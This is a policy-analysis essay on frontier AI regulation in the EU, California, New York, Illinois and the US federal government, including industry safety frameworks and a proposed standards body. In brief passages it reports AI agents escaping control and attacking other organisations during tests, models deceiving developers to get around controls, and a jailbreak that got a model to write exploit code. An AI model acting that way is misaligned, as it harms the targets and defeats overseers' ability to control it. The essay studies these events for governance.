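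The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, with the later dates as a backstop. Legislators instead fixed the start at those later dates (Leaseurope, 2026). The Commission's version would have reduced the chance that companies would have to comply without instructions, but it would also have given companies on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, at least until the backstop dates. The fixed dates remove that incentive if companies believe the EU won't move them again.

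The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally doesn't have to meet them until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without complying. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on the market.

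### Adding general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this gap hard to ignore. The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on these models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

In November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy objected to putting untested rules for these models into law and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. Developers would have published basic information about their models and faced no penalties at first. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which would have had to follow the legal rules.

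Their objection to untested rules was reasonable, because there was no agreed method in 2023 for measuring whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But their proposal would have given companies little reason to adopt costly measures unless they expected penalties soon.

Negotiators settled on a mixture in which the Act contains the duties and fines, and a code supplies the detail. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, also have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new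 law, so legislators had at least partly prepared for the possibility that the number was wrong.

### Writing the code

The AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They began in September 2024 and published three drafts for comment before the final version. About a thousand people and organisations took part. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which some campaign groups criticised as privileged access. The independent experts wrote the text, although industry and government both had a great deal of influence over it.

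The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect. If it had not been ready by August, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had reason to think that blocking them might lead to worse rules.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about twenty other companies had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

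A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still obey the Act, but has to find another way to show that it does. Companies that stayed out of Responsible Care or the DNA synthesis companies' protocol had no equivalent legal duty. Because the Act also binds companies that don't sign, they gain less from free-riding.

### One duty in practice

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It does not specify who inside the company should do this, so a developer could give the job to a junior employee with no influence over decisions.

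The code goes much further. Its eighth commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines in detail:

- overseeing how the company handles risk, for example through a committee of the board;
- managing the risks themselves, which might fall to the executives who run research and products;
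- supporting and monitoring that work;
- providing assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate, for example through internal audit.

The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Its Safety and Security Framework (the code's name for a developer's safety framework) must describe who is responsible for what.

Anthropic already had a similar arrangement. Its October 2024 safety policy provided for a "responsible scaling officer" to make sure the policy was carried out, and the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Under the code, a company can be sure its arrangement is adequate only if the executive who monitors risk does not also run activities that create it, such as developing models. A chief science officer might not meet that condition. The code thus took an idea that at least one company had tried and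 added a separation of duties that the company had not clearly made.

Even the code was ambiguous. The Commission's study found that this part of the commitment needed the most clarification, and it supplied a detailed checklist. The study came out in October 2026, more than two years after the Act and nearly three months after enforcement began. Until then, a company that wanted to comply in good faith had to work out much of the meaning for itself.

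### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act may have been useful shortly before enforcement began. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations before the public knew, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies might have done so anyway, but both knew enforcement was days or weeks away.

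The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

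In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

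Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not until January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December 2026, it had not announced a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

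A case against either company could test how well the law fits current AI. The Act exempts some research, and the attacks happened during internal tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat them as failures of risk assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act is based on the assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor description of agents that plan and adapt over long tasks. They also find that the Act barely addresses malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive precautions against it. The experts who later wrote the code filled that gap, but a code can't extend the Act to activities it exempts.

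It is also unclear how well the AI Office can check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model itself, which is more than the American government had over DNA suppliers for most of their history, but it needs enough skilled staff to carry out the evaluations.

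### Did the law come too early?

The EU set its dates for the high-risk track too early. Companies that prepared for August 2026 had to guess what the standards would require, and the public will wait at least a year longer for protection.

The delay does not show that the EU should have waited for industry to write the standards before legislating. The committee needed more than three years to deliver one standard even with a formal request and a law on the way, and it probably would not have moved faster without them. High-risk systems also come from thousands of companies in unrelated industries. A lift manufacturer and a seller of recruitment software have little reason to define acceptable accuracy together. Legislators could instead have passed the same duties with a later start date, or asked the Commission to prepare common specifications from the outset in case the committee was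 late.

The code of practice is better evidence that a legal deadline can produce detail. Experts wrote it in under ten months, and most leading Western developers signed it. A second code, for the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content, had been signed by more than 180 organisations by early August 2026, according to Help Net Security. Without the Act, companies would probably have kept revising their own frameworks, but they would have had little reason to accept a common text written by outsiders and let a regulator check their compliance.

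The deadline cannot be the whole explanation, because the standards committee also had deadlines and missed them. The code's drafters dealt with far fewer companies and did not need a consensus of national standards bodies. They could also start from safety frameworks that several developers had already published, which supports having a concrete proposal early and gives industry some credit for the first drafts. But those drafts were still unfinished when the Act became law, and government organised the work that turned them into a common code before it could fine a developer for ignoring the code.

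## State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The safety frameworks that gave the EU's experts a starting point also became the basis of laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws require the largest AI developers to publish a framework. Companies had been writing and using frameworks for about two years before California passed the first of these laws, so this is fairly close to an industry-first case. But the companies did not write the laws, and several fought the first attempt to pass one.

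### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller company, followed with their own. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks. Governments were therefore encouraging the practice before any of them required it.

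A company's framework lists capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The company tests each new generation of models for these capabilities. If a model crosses a threshold, the framework requires the company to adopt stronger precautions, such as tighter security against theft or filters that block dangerous requests. But when the framework is voluntary, the company largely checks itself and faces no legal penalty for ignoring the results.

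Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, spent months drafting their policy. In July 2024, Anthropic told a California legislator that they had still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch (Anthropic, 2024).

### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

The California legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers write a "safety and security protocol" much like a safety framework. At that point the bill also set standards for the protocol. A company's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe, and the company had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would help define the standards, and the state could sue for large penalties before anyone had been harmed.

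Anthropic refused to support this version. It argued that enforcing rules before any harm occurs might suit a mature industry with known good practices, but that its own policy was the first of its kind and less than a year old. It also argued that an agency that had never built a frontier model might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe, and that detailed rules might lock companies into poor methods.

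Anthropic already had its own scheme when it raised this worry about premature rules. But it also wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, and it proposed a different law in three parts. Developers would have to publish a plan but could decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to follow their plans or lied about them. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it.

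The third part, liability, matters most, but it deters the worst outcomes less than it should. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Liability also comes too late to prevent harm to the people already hurt, and can only compensate those who survive.

In August the legislature removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury from the bill, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. On 21 August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. The company still worried that a state agency could issue binding requirements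 for auditors and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

Amodei also thought good practice could be settled enough for stricter rules in as little as two or three years, which would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

Other companies were less willing to compromise. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Elon Musk as a cautious supporter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called the requirements "premature". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) describes the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and notes that it required no licence. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

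### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

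Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He did not argue for waiting until industry had a better proposal.

Newsom asked outside experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California develop what he called "workable guardrails", according to The Japan Times (2024). In June 2025 the experts, a mostly academic group, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its principle was "trust but verify", and it recommended transparency, reporting of harmful incidents, and thresholds that could change with the technology, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

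Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law drew on practices developed by companies and principles set out by academics, while campaigners did much of the pushing for it.

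### What SB 53 kept

The statute draws on industry practice. Its findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), state that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers were not reporting enough. The table compares the law with the final text of the vetoed bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
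|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modified versions | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the main duties and fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, and had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content, but must publish the plan and follow it |
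| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable, and developers had to be able to shut a model down | No equivalent rule |
| Audit | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor | None |
| Liability | State could sue for damages, and the quality of the plan counted as evidence | No new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
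| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

If a developer spent $200 million on computing power to train a model and then broke the rules in a way that hurt someone, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined.

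SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect, since it fines a company for ignoring its own framework even if nobody gets hurt. SB 1047 reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it.

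Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain very well how SB 53 differs from it. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its revenue test leaves out start-ups that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. It doesn't cover small, specialised models, although the legislature found that they may need legislation later. Its main duties don't depend on where a company deploys its model. SB 53's larger changes were to drop the audits, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the new grounds for suing developers. Industry's warnings that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California may therefore have mattered more than the veto message suggests.

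SB 53 closely matches the first two parts of the law Anthropic proposed in July 2024 and omits the third. Anthropic had also requested the bill's 15-day deadline, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with an incident. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

The definition of an incident also became narrower. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model would have counted if it clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, it counts only if it causes death or injury. The narrower definition means a developer may have no duty to report an attack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. If such an attack injures nobody and falls far short of a catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the duty does not apply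 if the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. As Salib (2025) explains in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, that version covered developers spending at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million.

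New York later amended the act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised, and argues that they amount to a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models everywhere.

Illinois requires third-party audits, the main provision that California had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the act also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results. The act had support from both parties. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New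 Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to build on the work they already do for California and New York. It also gives auditors time to hire staff and work out their methods. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, so American developers will face their first compulsory audits two years later than they would have without the veto.

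### Was an imperfect bill better than none?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote his article in reply to people who accepted that AI could cause disasters but opposed the bills meant to prevent them, particularly Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball. Frazier had argued that the RAISE Act's penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that New York's attorney general lacked resources, that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might not be enough qualified auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar complaints about SB 1047.

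Salib accepted much of this criticism but thought it gave weak grounds for opposing the bills. Every law uses some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget, so the same objections would apply to almost any law. Vague terms can even help when nobody yet knows which precautions work best, because they let companies choose their own. He argued that opposing a decent bill makes sense only if one can describe a better one and has reason to think it will pass. He expected no federal safety law soon and thought most AI bills were much worse than these two, so rejecting them would probably lead to a worse law or none.

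SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, so he somewhat understated its requirements when he wrote that neither bill imposed any particular safety measure. His broader point stands, since the bill left most technical choices to companies.

The veto of California's SB 1047 led to another law, SB 53, within a year. Whether SB 53 is worse depends on the reader's view of the earlier bill. Someone who mainly feared clumsy rules can reasonably prefer SB 53, which is simpler and requires companies to do things they had already shown they could do. But it lacks SB 1047's audits and ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which is a loss for anyone who thought that bill was the bare minimum. The extra year made the law better informed in some ways, but it did not produce the method for testing models that SB 1047 had lacked.

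Salib did better in predicting that once one state had a well-drafted law, others might copy it. He was replying to critics who feared that each state would write different rules, many of whom wanted federal preemption to prevent this. Illinois modelled its act largely on California's and New York's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but three states are too few to show that the rest will do the same.

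### Ball's private oversight bodies

Before he joined OpenAI, Ball had described an approach he thought would be better. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one. Each organisation would audit its members once a year and certify those that met its standards.

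In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. Suppose a criminal used a model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital and the hospital sued the developer. A jury might have to decide whether an uncertified developer had taken reasonable care, but a certified developer would be protected from the claim unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

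Ball supports this exchange because he thinks courts are badly suited to setting AI standards. He argues that if lawsuits are the main way to control AI, judges and juries without technical expertise will write the first standards, based on whichever accidents reach them. He compares AI to electricity, whose suppliers aren't liable for crimes their customers commit with it. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer, unlike an electricity supplier, can train its model to refuse some harmful requests. Anthropic cited this difference in its July 2024 letter to argue that developers should share liability.

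Ball also wanted several private bodies to compete, so that they would find cheaper and better ways to check companies. Developers might all choose the most lenient body. Ball's answer is that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection. This would give each developer a reason to avoid a lax body, because it could lose protection after an accident at another developer certified by the same body.

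The same feature could make the commission reluctant to act, much as the SEC could hardly use its power to end the NASD's registration. Frontier developers are so few that most might join the same body, and the commission would then have to remove protection from careful and careless companies alike. A power to fine the private body or replace its managers would be easier to use.

Ball's plan separates the three claims about timing unusually clearly. Its standards would be concrete, but organisations independent of the developers would write them, and meeting them would give developers no legal protection until a legislature had created the system. The plan also depends on developers expecting to lose lawsuits over misuse. Otherwise, protection from those lawsuits is worth little to them, and they have no reason to accept an audit.

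Two California bills included parts of this approach. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. It addresses the quality of auditors but gives developers no protection.

### When a company weakens its framework

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework contains, so a company can comply with the law while promising very little. Anthropic warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone could let companies declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It also wanted liability or some other hard incentive, which SB 53 did not provide.

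In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. That pledge had been the most demanding part of the industry's first framework, and SB 53 was partly based on such frameworks.

California's SB 53 lets a developer weaken its safety framework without anyone's approval, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This disclosure rule is useful because a company can't weaken its framework quietly or claim to follow a commitment that it has abandoned. Critics, customers and legislators can read the explanation and respond.

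The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because the state can sue a developer that pledges to pause and then carries on, but not one that carries on without having made the pledge. The fine is small for a company of this size, but a lawsuit would be embarrassing, and a cautious lawyer would presumably advise the company to promise only what it is sure to do. This doesn't mean that SB 53 caused Anthropic's revision, since a pledge to pause alone is hard to keep while rivals continue development, with or without the law.

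SB 1047 would have offered more protection. Developers would have had to describe the conditions in which they would shut down a model, which comes close to requiring a pause policy. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if their own plan allowed it. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its plan with those of its competitors. This would help if one company fell behind the others, but much less if all of them weakened their plans together. The EU's law sets a firmer minimum, because a developer must reduce systemic risks even if its framework barely covers them.

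Illinois's audits will solve only part of the problem. An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its framework, which someone reading the published framework can't. But if the audit mainly compares the company's conduct with its own commitments, a company with modest commitments will pass more easily. Outside certification of chemical plants had a similar weakness.

The legislators behind these laws thought more was needed. On 3 September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five sponsors from the three states called on the frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework together, establish it immediately and let third parties verify it. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than government could act and that the companies had the technical expertise. They also wrote that their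 request did not replace state, federal or international action.

So the sponsors wanted industry to write the scheme and government to keep working at the same time. A joint agreement could also make it easier for companies to keep a pledge to pause, since each would know that its rivals had accepted the same terms. But the statement did not protect the companies from federal antitrust law.

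## United States federal government and the AI companies in 2026

Congress had the power to change federal antitrust law, unlike the state legislators who asked AI companies to agree on a pace. But the Trump administration began the summer of 2026 officially opposed to much regulation of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as resisting anything like "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Yet by the end of June the administration had forced Anthropic's newest models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back a release.

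The federal government had also started work on a formal scheme. An executive order of 2 June gave security officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models were "covered frontier models". It also envisaged up to 30 days of government access before a company released such a model. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

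### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. A technique for getting around such safeguards is called a *jailbreak*.

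At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model. Spencer Fane reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

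The letter came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

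Lawyers doubted that the Act reached this far. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. People use Fable 5 by sending it requests over the internet and never receive a copy of the model. Export control experts told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that each of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter targeted the models themselves.

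The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others shared its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that, according to Spencer Fane, called the threat overstated.

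Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the bureau, later defended the order before Congress. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reported that he added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for the assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached this view only after the order.

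On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

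### Was there a scheme to follow?

The order had three of the four faults of a poorly designed rule. It had the wrong target, since officials were worried about a jailbreak but restricted users by nationality, which by itself would have left an American criminal free to use the same technique. Anthropic could comply only by shutting out every user. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order also caused great disruption for little added safety, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. The order was easy to revise, however, and Lutnick withdrew it in less than three weeks.

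This is good evidence that government can act clumsily when it lacks a concrete proposal. Anthropic itself acknowledged that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one that would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
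- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's evidence is right, because weaker models could do the same work. An official who had this scale in June might have asked for a fix and left the model online. But the draft mainly dealt with how developers should respond, so government would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

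The suspension is much weaker evidence for keeping government out. Companies could have agreed on such a scale before June, but it took an official order to get them started. Anthropic itself wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The lack of a process also made it harder to trust the government's motives. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the order. But because the order gave no specific reasons, Anthropic had little to challenge, and outsiders could not tell whether it was a security measure or a punishment.

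In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Although this was a request, it came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, and OpenAI would have known what could follow a refusal.

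### Three plans for a regulator

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published plans for regulating frontier AI around this time. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release. As Axios observes, they disagreed about whether government alone should make the final decision.

Amodei's plan came out two days before the order against Fable 5. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that each developer should regularly publish reports on its overall risk and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

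In July, Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. He thought industry should provide most of its funding so that it could hire excellent staff and afford large-scale testing. Companies would submit models for review voluntarily at first, and review could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman, writing in the *Financial Times*, preferred an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

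| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Federal agency | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | International forum led by the US |
| Who tests models | Developers and independent evaluators | The standards body | Outside testers |
| Who can block a model | The agency, from the first day | Nobody at first, but possibly the body later | The forum, by withholding certification |
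| What happens to a company that refuses | It cannot release the model | Nothing at first, but it might later lose access to the market | It could lose access to frontier models and markets |

Amodei's agency would have the strongest powers, but it would need to know which test results justify using them. Otherwise it could repeat the mistakes of June, even with better legal authority. Hassabis's body would have time to develop its tests while membership was voluntary, but there is a risk that membership would stay voluntary. Companies would have more reason to accept demanding reviews if they believed the reviews would soon be compulsory, as in the economists' models of bargaining under the threat of a law. Altman's forum depends on how much a company or country would lose by staying out, and a country with good models and a large market of its own might not lose much.

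OpenAI also published a framework for federal law, eight days before Anthropic's. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a detailed review by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI's framework specified federal preemption "far more fully" than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. The review concluded that most of what would make the system work did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

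One argument for having industry write the scheme is its technical knowledge, which is most useful for deciding what to measure and what result should trigger action. But OpenAI left much of that work to government. It was more thorough about overriding state laws, which requires legal rather than technical expertise and would directly benefit the company.

### A standards body without government oversight

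Hassabis's proposal made the most progress. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Most public information about the body comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises the report and follow-up coverage but notes that her outlet had not independently verified the story.

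According to these reports, the companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. If this is right, the companies wanted government as a partner and went ahead without it when it would not commit, rather than choosing to go first because they feared clumsy rules.

The body would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the reports did not explain how it would enforce them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the companies were still considering whether it should test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the White House science office, as possible chief executives. In late September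 the Authority was still a plan, with a provisional name and no announced leader.

Without federal oversight, the new body would be closer to the Investment Bankers Conference of the 1930s, which had no enforcement powers, than to FINRA. It would also need to be careful about antitrust law if its standards limited how fast members could develop models.

Some companies may not want to join. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination and thought each company should be responsible for its own products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with those developers, but people raised the same questions about the dealers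 who ran Nasdaq.

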